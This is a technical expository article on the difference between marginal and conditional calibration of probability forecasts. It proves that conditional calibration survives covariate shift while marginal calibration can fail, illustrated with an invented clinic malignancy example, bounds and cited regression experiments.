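# Why Conditional Calibration Survives Covariate Shift and Marginal Calibration Does Not

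## Forecasts, features and two meanings of calibration

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a yes-or-no question, such as 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow or 0.1 that a growth is malignant. No single outcome can show a forecast of 0.7 to be wrong, since both a dry day and a wet day are compatible with it, but a long run of forecasts can be checked. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days given 0.7, about 20% of the days given 0.2, and so on for every number used. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, trace the idea to early work on rain forecasts in meteorology. Medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers now apply the same check to estimates of disease risk and to the outputs of classifiers.

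Checking calibration requires knowing the true answers, for example whether it rained. A question is resolvable if its true answer eventually becomes known, so that a forecast on it can be scored, and unresolvable otherwise. People want probabilities for many unresolvable questions, such as whether a growth that no surgeon ever removed was malignant, or whether a man who died before anyone tested the evidence had committed the crime. A forecaster is scored on one population of questions and then used on another. Whether its record is still informative there depends on which kind of calibration it has, because the word refers to two different properties.

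### Features and the true conditional rate

Let Y be 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. Let X be the question's features, meaning the recorded description of the question and the evidence used to make the forecast. The forecaster is a function f that gives a numerical forecast f(x) for each feature value x. Two questions with the same features therefore get the same forecast, even if they differ in other ways.

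The true conditional rate is the probability that the answer is yes given the features:

η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

η(x) is the share of questions with record x in the population whose answer is yes. It averages over any differences between those questions that the record leaves out. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues make this point about patients in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. Two groups with identical recorded predictors can have different rates of disease if they differ in a variable that the model left out, but this does not make the model's risks wrong relative to the predictors it has. The choice of what to include in the record therefore affects which rates count as correct.

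The remaining definitions use a small invented example. A clinic wants the probability that a growth is malignant. It records whether the growth's outline on the scan is irregular or smooth and whether a blood marker is raised or normal. The resolvable questions are the growths that surgeons remove and a laboratory examines, and the four combinations of features are equally common among them. For each combination, the table gives the true malignancy rate and the probabilities that three forecasters state. The last row gives the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). In the column of true rates, this is the error of a forecaster who states exactly those rates.

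| Growth | True rate η(x) | Base-rate forecaster | Overconfident forecaster | Scan-only forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular outline, marker raised | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Irregular outline, marker normal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Smooth outline, marker raised | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Smooth outline, marker normal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Average squared error | 0.165 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.1875 |

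The selection in this example is realistic. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates how to check an algorithm for ovarian cancer using data from women whom doctors had selected for surgery to remove a tumour.

### Calibration given the forecast, calibration given the features

Marginal calibration is the property that the rain example describes. Among all questions in a population that receive the forecast p, a share p turn out yes:

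E[Y | f(X) = p] = p, for every number p that the forecaster uses.

(Y is 0 or 1, so its average is simply the share of yes answers.)

Conditional calibration compares the forecast with the true rate for each feature value separately:

f(x) = η(x), for every feature value x that occurs.

The two conditions are easy to run together because both sound like "the probabilities are right". A little algebra separates them. Let r(x) be the share of resolvable questions that have features x. The questions that receive the forecast p are those whose features the forecaster maps to p, and the share of yes answers among them is

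E[Y | f(X) = p] = Σ r(x) η(x) / Σ r(x),

where both sums run over the feature values x with f(x) = p. So marginal calibration is a condition on an average of true rates. It requires that the average over each pool of questions with a common forecast equal that forecast, and it leaves the individual rates inside the pool free.

Conditional calibration implies marginal calibration. If f(x) = η(x) everywhere, then every feature value in the pool at p has true rate p, so the pool's average rate is also p. The converse is false, as the scan-only forecaster in the table shows. It gives 0.75 to every growth with an irregular outline. Half of those growths have a true rate of 0.9 and half have a true rate of 0.6, so 75% of them are malignant. Likewise, 25% of the growths in the 0.25 pool are malignant. The forecaster is therefore marginally calibrated, but its forecast does not equal the true rate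 for any kind of growth in the clinic's records.

### The base-rate forecaster and the one-to-one forecaster

Two extreme cases show how far apart the properties can lie, and when they come together.

The base-rate forecaster gives every question the same number, the overall share of yes answers. In the clinic that number is 0.5. All the questions fall into one pool and half of them come out yes, so marginal calibration holds perfectly. But the forecast does not use the scan or the blood test, so it gives a doctor no information about any single growth. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, use the same forecaster to argue that calibration and accuracy are essentially independent, because it is calibrated but its accuracy is at chance level.

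The squared errors in the table support this. The overconfident forecaster is not calibrated, since only 75% of the growths it puts at 0.9 are malignant, but its squared error is 0.21, lower than the base-rate forecaster's 0.25. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, split an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty that was there to begin with. A calibration check measures only miscalibration. The overconfident forecaster's score is 0.0225 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.21. The base-rate forecaster has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, which leaves the full 0.25.

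At the other extreme, a one-to-one forecaster never assigns the same number to two feature values, so it can be marginally calibrated only if it is conditionally calibrated. Suppose it assigns 0.8 only to growths with an irregular outline and a raised marker, whose true rate of malignancy is 0.9. The pool at 0.8 then contains only that kind of growth, so its malignancy rate is also 0.9 and marginal calibration fails. In general, if x is the only feature value with f(x) = p, the average above has a single term and E[Y | f(X) = p] = η(x). Marginal calibration then requires η(x) = p = f(x) for each x, which is conditional calibration. The two properties can therefore differ only when different feature values share a forecast.

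Gupta and colleagues prove that a forecaster is marginally calibrated if and only if the feature values can be sorted into groups such that the forecast is always the true rate of the question's group. If a forecaster is marginally calibrated, sorting by the forecast itself produces such groups. Conversely, a forecaster who states group rates gives the same number only to groups with the same rate, and pooling groups that all have the rate p leaves the rate at p. Putting everything into one group gives the base-rate forecaster, and giving every feature value its own group gives η. The scan-only forecaster sorts by scan and ignores the blood test, and a marker-only forecaster, stating 0.65 and 0.35, would be marginally calibrated too. A perfect calibration record is consistent with any of these, so we can't tell from the record which sorting produced it.

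A program that reads rich evidence and returns many decimal places will rarely repeat a forecast, so strictly speaking its marginal calibration would be conditional calibration. But nobody could test it, because each forecast value would come with a single question, answered yes or no. Testers therefore pool neighbouring forecasts, for instance into tenths, which makes cases with different evidence share a value. Such a test checks only the marginal calibration of the pooled forecasts.

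Gupta and colleagues use an earlier result by Barber to show that, when no single feature value has a positive probability, no procedure can give a one-to-one forecaster narrow confidence intervals for the true rate that are valid for every distribution of the data. For a constant forecaster, a short interval around the observed share of yes answers is enough. Gupta and colleagues extend the impossibility result to every forecaster whose possible outputs fill an interval, which includes all the usual parametric models.

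### The ladder from the overall mean to single feature values

Van Calster and colleagues arrange these ideas in four levels for medical risk models, each of which implies the ones below it.

The lowest level is mean calibration, or "calibration-in-the-large", which requires the average forecast to equal the overall event rate, E[f(X)] = P(Y = 1). The overconfident forecaster passes, since forecasts of 0.9 for half the growths and 0.1 for the other half average to 0.5, the event rate.

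The next level is weak calibration. The tester fits a logistic curve that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the forecast, and the curve must have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. For the overconfident forecaster the slope is 0.5, because the log-odds of 0.75 are exactly half those of 0.9. Real models can also be overconfident. Van Calster and colleagues report that a model for coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, had a slope of 0.63 on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Passing this test proves little, since a logistic regression fitted in the standard way has the right intercept and slope on its own development data by construction. In one simulation in the hierarchy paper, a model that ignores a strong interaction between two predictors has a perfect logistic calibration curve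 on those data, but a more flexible curve shows that it is miscalibrated.

The third level, moderate calibration, is the same as marginal calibration, so among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, 10 in 100 have the event. The fourth, strong calibration, is conditional calibration, which requires the predicted risk to match the event rate for every combination of predictor values. To show the difference, Van Calster and colleagues simulate patients with four predictors of three values each, which makes 81 combinations, and test a model that overstates the effect of two predictors and understates that of the other two. The errors cancel within each level of predicted risk, so the calibration curve lies on the diagonal even though the 81 combinations scatter on both sides of it.

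Van Calster and colleagues cite the base-rate forecaster to show why mean calibration, the lowest level, is insufficient as the sole criterion. But this forecaster also meets the third level, moderate calibration, since all patients share one predicted risk and the event rate among them equals that risk. Requiring moderate instead of mean calibration therefore rules out the overconfident forecaster but not the uninformative one.

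Many intermediate conditions lie between the third level and the fourth. Let A be information about the question, such as the blood marker, and require E[Y | f(X) = p, A = a] = p for every value a. As Moskvichev and Sejdinovic describe, this condition is marginal calibration if A is empty, calibration within groups if A is a group label, and conditional calibration if A is the full set of features X. The scan-only forecaster is calibrated within the two scan groups but not within the marker groups. Of the growths it puts at 0.75, 90% are malignant when the marker is raised and 60% when it is normal. Multicalibration requires the condition to hold for a whole collection of groups at once. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) sets out the same ordering for forecasts of quantities, with individual calibration at the strong end and average calibration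 at the weak end. In its example, a forecaster's predicted medians are correct on average, although the outcome always falls below the median for men and above it for women.

Van Calster and colleagues call the top level of the ladder utopian. It requires the model to have the right form, including every non-linear effect and interaction, and even checking for it takes a great deal of data. When they spread 100 simulated patients over the 81 input combinations, many combinations contained one patient and so had an observed rate of 0 or 1. A correctly specified model developed on 10,000 patients and tested on another 10,000 still had combinations off the diagonal. The plot was nearly perfect only with 10 million patients for development and 10 million for testing. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when no single input has positive probability, no finite dataset can verify that a non-random forecaster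 is individually calibrated.

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that modellers should aim for moderate calibration. They prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are never worse, by a standard measure of clinical benefit, than treating everyone or treating no one. Their advice is probably right for a hospital that can validate the model on the patients it will treat. But the proof averages over the same population in which the calibration holds, so it gives no direct assurance about a set of questions if nobody has checked a sample of them.

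### Names that mean different things

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, and "marginal calibration" has at least two meanings other than the one used here. In forecast evaluation, it is the weakest condition in a hierarchy. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) defines it as agreement between the average forecast and the overall distribution of outcomes, and uses "auto-calibration" for the condition E[Y | f(X) = p] = p.

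Some papers on label shift, where the overall share of each class changes while the features typical of each class stay the same, use "marginal calibration" to mean calibration class by class. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) call a classifier marginally calibrated if, for each class taken alone, the questions that receive a given probability for that class belong to it at that rate. With three or more classes, this is weaker than requiring the whole list of probabilities to be right. In one of their examples, the classifier gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) where the true rates are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), but it still meets the definition because errors on other questions offset its errors on each class. For yes/no questions, Resin and colleagues show that class-wise calibration is the same as auto-calibration, the meaning used here.

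"Conditional" is worse, because it can refer to either side of the distinction. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) uses "conditional calibration" for the property tested by a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. That property conditions only on the forecast, so it is what this section calls marginal calibration. Gneiting and Resin also condition on the forecast, and mention that other authors call calibration relative to the features "strong" or "individual". They deliberately leave it out, following the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that a forecaster's performance should be judged only from the forecasts and outcomes, not from how the forecasts were made. Under that principle, auto-calibration is the strongest possible requirement. "Strong calibration" is ambiguous too, since Van Calster and colleagues use it for calibration at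 every combination of features, while Moskvichev and Sejdinovic use it for calibration given the forecast. The only reliable way to tell which meaning is intended is to check what appears to the right of the conditioning bar in the formula.

### Two ways for populations to differ

Let u(x) be the share of unresolvable questions with features x, as r(x) is the share among resolvable ones. Under covariate shift, u differs from r but η(x) is the same in both populations. In the clinic, half of the growths that surgeons remove have a smooth outline, and the share might be four in five among those left in place, but a smooth growth with a normal marker is malignant one time in ten in both groups. The weight ratio w(x) = u(x)/r(x) measures how much more common a feature value is among unresolvable questions than among resolvable ones. It is defined for every unresolvable question only under overlap,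 meaning that every feature value found among the unresolvable questions also occurs among the resolvable ones. Under concept shift, η(x) differs between the populations for some x, so the same record has a different chance of yes. Label shift usually brings concept shift. Garg and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, in which the probability that a patient has the disease can rise although the symptoms are the same. The feature shares and η can also both differ.

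## Why conditional calibration survives covariate shift

Suppose a forecaster states the true rate for every kind of question that gets answered, and unanswered questions of the same kind have the same rate. Then its forecasts are right for the unanswered questions too, even if the mix of kinds differs between answered and unanswered questions. The proof takes a few lines, and almost any error would be in the premises.

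Write η_r(x) for the true conditional rate among resolvable questions with features x, and η_u(x) for the rate among unresolvable ones. The premises are:

- Conditional calibration: f(x) = η_r(x) for every x that occurs among resolvable questions.
- Equal rates: η_u(x) = η_r(x) for every x that occurs in both populations.
- Overlap: every x that occurs among unresolvable questions also occurs among resolvable ones.

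The conclusion is that f(x) = η_u(x) for every x that occurs among unresolvable questions.

### The proof

Take any feature value x found among the unresolvable questions. By overlap, x also occurs among the resolvable ones, so η_r(x) exists. Conditional calibration gives f(x) = η_r(x), and equal rates gives η_r(x) = η_u(x). Therefore f(x) = η_u(x). Since x was arbitrary, the forecaster is conditionally calibrated on the unresolvable questions.

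The argument does not use the weight ratio w. Smooth growths with a normal marker could be a hundred times more common among the growths left in place than among those removed, and 0.1 would still be the right forecast for them. The forecaster does not need w, whereas methods that repair a forecaster with only marginal calibration require it. Gupta and colleagues, for example, weight each observed outcome by w, and their guarantee requires that w be known and bounded, or at least that a consistent estimate of it exist.

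Marginal calibration in the new population follows, since conditional calibration implies it in any population. The average over each pool now uses the shares u(x) instead of r(x), but it is still an average of rates that all equal p:

E_u[Y | f(X) = p] = Σ u(x) η_u(x) / Σ u(x) = Σ u(x) p / Σ u(x) = p.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) use the same averaging step in *Expectation Consistency Loss* to prove that, under covariate shift, the share of yes answers at a given forecast stays the same if and only if the pool's average true rate does. A conditionally calibrated forecaster always meets this condition because every case in the pool has the same true rate, so changing the weights does not change the average.

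### What happens without each premise

Suppose conditional calibration fails, so that f(x) differs from η(x) for some x. Covariate shift leaves the error at x unchanged, but x may become more or less common. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic give a synthetic example. The only feature is a number x between −1 and 1, the true rate is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the forecaster states 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), which is too extreme. They draw 1,000 values of x from a bell-shaped distribution and move its centre from −1 to 1. The forecaster's error is always 0 at x = 0 and about 0.30 at x = 0.5, so they argue that a good measure of calibration error should stay constant as the centre moves, and they propose one that they claim is less sensitive to the shift. But a user who cares about the average error will see it change, because a population centred on 0 contains many questions with small errors and one centred on 0.5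 contains few.

Without equal rates, the last step of the proof fails. Suppose surgeons also feel each growth by hand and tend to leave the soft ones in place, but nobody records the texture. Among smooth growths with a normal marker, 10% of those removed might then be malignant, compared with 3% of those left in place. A forecaster conditionally calibrated on the removed growths would state 0.1 for both groups, which is 0.07 too high for those left in place. Checking more removed growths would not reveal this error, because the forecast is correct for them.

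Without overlap, conditional calibration does not constrain the forecast for some of the new questions. Suppose the clinic also records age and its surgeons never operate on anyone over 90. Two forecasters could both state the true rate for every younger patient, while one states 0.05 for everyone over 90 and the other states 0.95. Their forecasts on resolvable questions would be identical, so no score on those questions could show which forecaster to believe about the oldest patients. Overlap is doubtful for many unresolvable questions, since the more detailed the record, the harder it is to find a resolvable question that matches it.

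For the same reason, the equal-rates premise applies only where both rates exist. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes the corresponding assumption only for feature values with non-zero density in both populations.

When features are continuous, each single value has probability zero, so conditional calibration can only mean that f(x) = η_r(x) except on a set of values with probability zero among resolvable questions. A forecaster might state the true rate everywhere except where some measurement equals exactly 5, and no sample of resolvable questions would reveal the error. If that measurement equals 5 for half of the unresolvable questions, the forecasts for that half are wrong. Overlap must therefore mean that any set of feature values with probability zero among resolvable questions also has probability zero among unresolvable ones.

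### What else carries over, and what does not

When all the premises hold, calibration also survives within any subgroup defined by the features. The averaging step still works when its sums are restricted to a subgroup, such as growths with a raised marker, because every true rate in the pool is still p. This argument doesn't cover subgroups defined by something outside the record, and the forecaster may be miscalibrated on them even in the old population.

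Van Calster and colleagues' guarantee for decisions extends to the unresolvable questions as well, because it applies wherever marginal calibration holds.

The forecaster also remains the best that the features allow. Its expected squared error on questions with features x is

η(x)(1 − η(x)) + (f(x) − η(x))².

The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero if f(x) = η(x). Then, in any population that meets the premises, no forecaster using the same features has a lower expected squared error than f.

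But the best available forecast may still be poor. Suppose the growths left in place all have one worrying sign and one reassuring one, with 20% irregular with a normal marker and 80% smooth with a raised marker. The forecaster that states the true rates is perfectly calibrated on these growths, but its average squared error rises from 0.165 among the removed growths to 0.24, close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always forecasting 0.5. A doctor who goes with the more likely diagnosis under the forecast is right 75% of the time among the removed growths and 60% of the time among those left. Discrimination falls from 0.085 to 0.0064. If the two signs instead always agreed in the growths left in place, the squared error would be 0.09 and the doctor would be right 90% of the time.

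A good average score on resolvable questions does not carry over to unresolvable ones, even in the ideal case, because the mix of easy and hard questions determines much of the score and covariate shift changes that mix.

### When the forecasts are only approximately right

No real forecaster matches η exactly. Let the gap at x be |f(x) − η(x)|, and keep the equal-rates and overlap premises. Since u(x) = r(x) w(x), the average gap among unresolvable questions is

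Σ u(x) |f(x) − η(x)| = Σ r(x) w(x) |f(x) − η(x)| ≤ W · Σ r(x) |f(x) − η(x)|,

where W is the largest weight ratio. The average gap in the new population is therefore at most W times the average gap in the old one. It also limits the miscalibration that a reliability diagram would show there, since within each pool the difference between the forecast and the share of yes answers can't exceed the pool's average gap.

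The bound can be exact. Suppose a forecaster is off by 0.4 on 5% of resolvable questions and exactly right on the rest. Its average gap is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which most people would call excellent. Now suppose the same kinds of question make up half of the unresolvable ones, and the forecaster's error on each kind is unchanged. They are 0.5/0.05 = 10 times more common there, so the average gap is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, exactly ten times larger.

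The largest weight can be a very pessimistic guide if it belongs to a rare feature value. An alternative bound uses the mean squared weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average gap in the new population ≤ √(E_r[w²]) · √(E_r[(f − η)²]),

with both averages taken over resolvable questions. In the example, E_r[w²] is about 5.26 and the mean squared gap is 0.008, so the bound is 0.205, slightly above the true 0.20. The advantage appears when a feature value makes up 0.01% of resolvable questions and 1% of unresolvable ones, while the other questions keep their relative proportions. The largest weight is then 100, so with the same forecasting errors the first bound is 2, which is useless because a gap cannot exceed 1. The mean squared weight is only about 1.98 and the second bound is about 0.13.

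Because the weights average to 1 over resolvable questions, E_r[w²] equals 1 plus the variance of the weight. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, use the same inequality to bound the change in a calibration loss between two populations, and conclude that the variance of the weight is critical for whether calibration transfers. They point out that the ratio is unbounded wherever the new population has questions and the old one has none. The two bounds above are members of a family in which a higher power of the gap goes with a lower power of the weight. A theorem in *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) has an extra term of this type under covariate shift, an error multiplied by a norm of the ratio between the two populations. (Conformal prediction produces a set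 of possible answers that should contain the true one at a stated rate.)

The mean squared weight also measures how much the shift reduces the effective sample size. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that the error of a weighted calibration rule based on m examples shrinks as if there were only m/E_r[w²] of them, and that no rule of the same kind can do better than this on every problem. In the example above, 1,000 resolvable questions would have an effective sample size of about 190.

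If the other premises fail too, the bound gains two terms. Let δ be the largest difference between η_u(x) and η_r(x) at any shared feature value, and let s be the share of unresolvable questions whose features never occur among resolvable ones. A gap is at most 1, so

average gap among unresolvable questions ≤ W · (average gap among resolvable questions) + δ + s,

where W is now the largest weight over shared feature values. Better forecasting on resolvable questions can reduce the first term to zero, but it has no effect on δ or s.

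Even when δ and s are zero, the bounds are hard to apply in practice because they need the average gap from η, which a reliability diagram does not measure. The scan-only forecaster from the clinic has a perfect diagram but a gap of 0.15 on every growth. Its squared error exceeds that of the true rates by 0.1875 − 0.165 = 0.0225 = 0.15², but only someone who already knows the true rates' score could compute this difference.

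### Experiments with regression models

Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, tested a related claim for quantile forecasts of numerical outcomes. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. Average calibration requires this to hold over the whole population, and individual calibration requires it to hold for every feature value.

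One example in the paper shows how far average and individual calibration can differ. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the outcome be uniform between 0 and x. Among forecasters with average calibration at the 90% level, the one with the smallest average forecast states x when x is at most 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The outcome stays below this forecast 100% of the time when x is at most 0.9 and 0% of the time when x is above 0.9. An individually calibrated forecaster states 0.9x, and the outcome stays below that 90% of the time for every x, so the forecaster would still be calibrated if all new cases had x above 0.9.

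Their own method aims for individual calibration. It fits an ordinary regression model on half of the data, records the model's errors on the other half, and estimates the quantiles of the error at x from the errors at nearby feature values. This works only if nearby feature values have similar error quantiles, and with a finite sample the calibration is approximate.

They compared it with five other methods on test sets whose features differed from those of the training set. For wine, the training and test sets contained wines of different colours. For cars, they trained on cars from one place of origin and tested on cars from two others. For the Concrete and Boston datasets, they created an artificial shift by picking a random point in feature space and resampling 1,000 test examples from around it. The table gives the average difference between the stated quantile levels and the observed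 shares (lower is better). Isotonic recalibration, one of the five other methods, adjusts a model's stated levels to match the overall observed shares.

| Test set | Shift | Isotonic recalibration | Best of the five rivals | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Real | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Cars, origin 2 | Real | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.069 |
| Cars, origin 3 | Real | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
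| Concrete | Artificial | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.05 |
| Boston | Artificial | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The artificial shifts are the fairer test of the theorem because resampling by features alone leaves the relation between features and outcomes intact, and the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples. On Boston, isotonic recalibration had an error of 0.057 without the shift and 0.11 with it, while Liu and colleagues' method had an error of about 0.05 in both cases.

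The real shifts give weaker support. On wine, the new method's lead over its best rival is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and its error is 0.20, against about 0.017 when the training and test wines came from the same collection. One plausible reason is that the relation between features and outcome differs between red and white wines, or that the two colours barely overlap in their features. The theorem gives no guarantee in either case. On another measure, the largest error found in any part of the test data, the method did best on Concrete and Boston but worse than four of its five rivals on both car tests.

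## Why marginal calibration can fail under covariate shift

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to questions of two types, A and B. The answer is yes for 90% of type A and 50% of type B. Among the resolvable questions with this forecast, half are A and half are B, so the share of yes answers is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, which matches the forecast. Among the unresolvable questions with the same forecast, 10% are A and 90% are B, so the share is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, well below the forecast of 0.7.

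Both types keep their true rates and both occur in each population, so this is a covariate shift with full overlap. The only premise that fails is conditional calibration. The forecast was always 0.2 too low for A and 0.2 too high for B. These errors cancel in an even mix, but not when B becomes more common. Scoring more resolvable questions would not have exposed the problem, because even with a million of them in the same even mix, about 70% would still resolve yes.

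*Beyond calibration* (2022) describes how people often mistake a calibrated classifier's outputs for the true conditional rates. But a calibrated output is only the average of those rates over the inputs that receive it, so it depends on the mix of those inputs.

### How large the error is

The error after the shift has an exact formula. Let E_p be the average over resolvable questions with forecast p. Since u(x) = r(x) w(x), the share of yes answers among unresolvable questions with that forecast is

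E_u[Y | f(X) = p] = Σ r(x) w(x) η(x) / Σ r(x) w(x) = E_p[w η] / E_p[w],

where the sums run over the feature values with f(x) = p. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E_p[w η] = E_p[w] E_p[η] + Cov_p(w, η). Marginal calibration on the resolvable questions means that E_p[η] = p. Therefore

E_u[Y | f(X) = p] − p = Cov_p(w, η) / E_p[w].

After the shift, the calibration error at p equals the covariance between the weight ratio and the true rate, divided by the mean weight ratio, where both are computed over the old questions with forecast p.

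In the example, suppose the forecast 0.7 is equally common in both populations. Then A has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, B has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the mean weight is 1. The average of w η is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.54, so the covariance is 0.54 − 1 × 0.70 = −0.16, which matches the drop from 0.70 to 0.54. If the forecast 0.7 were half as common among the unresolvable questions, the weights would be 0.1 and 0.9, the covariance −0.08 and the mean weight 0.5, so the error would still be −0.08/0.5 = −0.16.

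A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the size of the error is at most

(standard deviation of w / mean of w) × (standard deviation of η),

with everything computed inside the pool. The first factor describes the shift and the second describes how different the questions are that the forecaster treats alike. In the example they are 0.8 and 0.2, and the bound is exact because there are only two types. *Beyond calibration* uses the term "grouping loss" for the loss due to variation of the true rate among cases with the same score. For squared error it is the average variance of η within a pool. The scan-only forecaster's grouping loss is 0.0225, which is the amount by which its squared error exceeded that of the true rates.

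One outcome per feature value does not show how large this variation is. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a calibrated predictor that outputs 50% for heads on coin flips. The coin may be fair, or the predictor may be unable to distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Single flips come up heads half the time in both cases, but pairs of flips of the same coin would reveal the difference. For the questions at 0.7, two independent outcomes with the same features would both be yes 49% of the time if every true rate were 0.7, and 53% of the time with an even mix of 0.9 and 0.5. The excess of 0.04 is the variance of η. Measuring it this way requires two outcomes for the same feature value, and these are rare when the features are detailed.

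In the earlier clinic example, 20% of the growths left in place are irregular with a normal marker, and 80% are smooth with a raised marker. The scan-only forecaster gives the irregular ones a 0.75 chance of malignancy, but 60% are malignant. It gives the smooth ones 0.25, but 40% are malignant. Its average squared error rises from 0.1875 to 0.2625, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

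The guarantee about decisions fails too. Suppose a doctor operates whenever the chance of malignancy exceeds 30%. If she trusts the scan-only forecasts, she leaves every smooth growth in place, although 40% of them are malignant. Net benefit at that threshold is one point for each malignant growth removed minus 3/7 of a point for each benign one, averaged over all patients. Following the forecasts gives a net benefit of 0.09, compared with 0.20 for operating on everyone.

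### When marginal calibration happens to survive

Marginal calibration survives a particular shift if and only if the covariance is zero in every pool that still occurs, which can happen in several ways.

Marginal calibration survives the shift if η is constant within each pool, which for a marginally calibrated forecaster is conditional calibration. It also survives if w is constant within each pool, because the shift then changes how often each forecast occurs but not the mix of questions behind it. Suppose four in five of the growths left in place are smooth, compared with half of those removed, and the marker is raised in half of each scan group in both populations. The scan-only forecaster then stays marginally calibrated, since 75% of irregular growths and 25% of smooth ones are still malignant.

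The weights can also vary without being correlated with the true rate, though this is a coincidence and not one to rely on. If a pool contains equal numbers of questions with true rates 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its overall rate stays at 0.7 when the number of 0.7 questions doubles and the other two types stay equal.

Constant weights are more plausible, and they arise when which questions get answered depends only on the forecast and chance. If surgeons chose which growths to remove using only the scan-only forecast and a lottery, the removed and remaining growths with the same forecast would have the same mix of markers. But real surgeons would also look at the blood test. If they prefer to remove growths with a raised marker, the weight ratio is low where the true rate is high, the covariance is negative, and the forecast is too high for the growths left in place in both scan groups. In general,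 marginal calibration is at risk whenever which questions get answered depends on relevant information that the forecaster ignores.

### Surviving every shift requires conditional calibration

A forecaster that is marginally but not conditionally calibrated can remain marginally calibrated under some covariate shifts, but at least one shift with overlap will make it marginally miscalibrated.

A forecaster that stays marginally calibrated under every covariate shift must have forecasts f(x) equal to the true rates η(x), except possibly on a set of probability zero. To prove this, suppose a forecaster is not conditionally calibrated. Then, among resolvable questions, either the feature values with η(x) > f(x) or those with η(x) < f(x) have positive probability. In the first case, let S be the set with η(x) > f(x), and build a new population that contains only the questions in S, in their old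 proportions, with η unchanged. This is a covariate shift, and overlap holds because every question in S occurs in the old population. For any forecast p that occurs in the new population, every question that receives p has a true rate above p, so the average true rate is above p and marginal calibration fails. In the second case, shifting to the set with η(x) < f(x) also makes marginal calibration fail.

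In the A/B example, S contains the type A questions, and the shift raises the rate of yes answers to 0.9. A much milder shift also breaks calibration. Raising A's share of the questions from 50% to 51% moves the pool's yes rate from 0.700 to 0.704. This error is small, but it grows in proportion to the change in A's share.

The closest published idea to this result is a definition by Zhao and colleagues. They call a forecaster adversarially group calibrated if it is approximately calibrated on average on every subset of the feature space that has probability at least δ. Restricting the population to such a subset is a covariate shift with weights of at most 1/δ, so a forecaster that meets their definition stays approximately calibrated on average under a large family of bounded shifts. The A/B forecaster would fail at δ = 0.5 because it is miscalibrated on type A, which makes up half the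 pool.

The proof does not give a practical test, because identifying S requires knowing η, nor does it show that real shifts are adversarial. Still, a record of marginal calibration gives no protection without some knowledge of the shift. Gupta and colleagues describe distribution-free guarantees as hopeless if the weight ratio is unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved.

### Changed composition and changed frequency

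Researchers usually summarise miscalibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average absolute difference between a forecast and the share of yes answers among the cases given that forecast, weighted by how often the forecast occurs. A covariate shift can change the ECE in two ways, and comparing the ECE before and after the shift does not separate them.

Let s_r(p) and s_u(p) be the shares of resolvable and unresolvable questions that receive the forecast p, and let e_r(p) and e_u(p) be the differences between the share of yes answers and p. Then

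ECE_u − ECE_r = Σ (s_u(p) − s_r(p)) |e_r(p)| + Σ s_u(p) (|e_u(p)| − |e_r(p)|).

The first sum is a frequency effect, in which the error at each forecast stays the same but some forecasts become more common. The second sum is a composition effect, in which the mix of questions behind a single forecast changes. For a marginally calibrated forecaster, e_r(p) is always zero, so the frequency effect is zero and any error after the shift comes from composition. A one-to-one forecaster has no composition effect, because each pool contains a single feature value.

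The synthetic test by Moskvichev and Sejdinovic has a single numerical feature x and overly extreme forecasts. It is an example of the one-to-one case, so only the frequency effect can occur. The forecaster's average gap is about 0.16 when the bell-shaped distribution of x is centred on 0, and about 0.26 when it is centred on 0.5. In their experiment, the ECE varied strongly as the centre moved, while their own measure, which compares outcomes with forecasts without weighting by how often each forecast occurs, stayed constant. They estimated the ECE by sorting forecasts into three wide bins. Each bin pools many values of x, so the mix within a bin also changes with the shift, and the binning may have created a composition effect that explains part of the change in their estimate.

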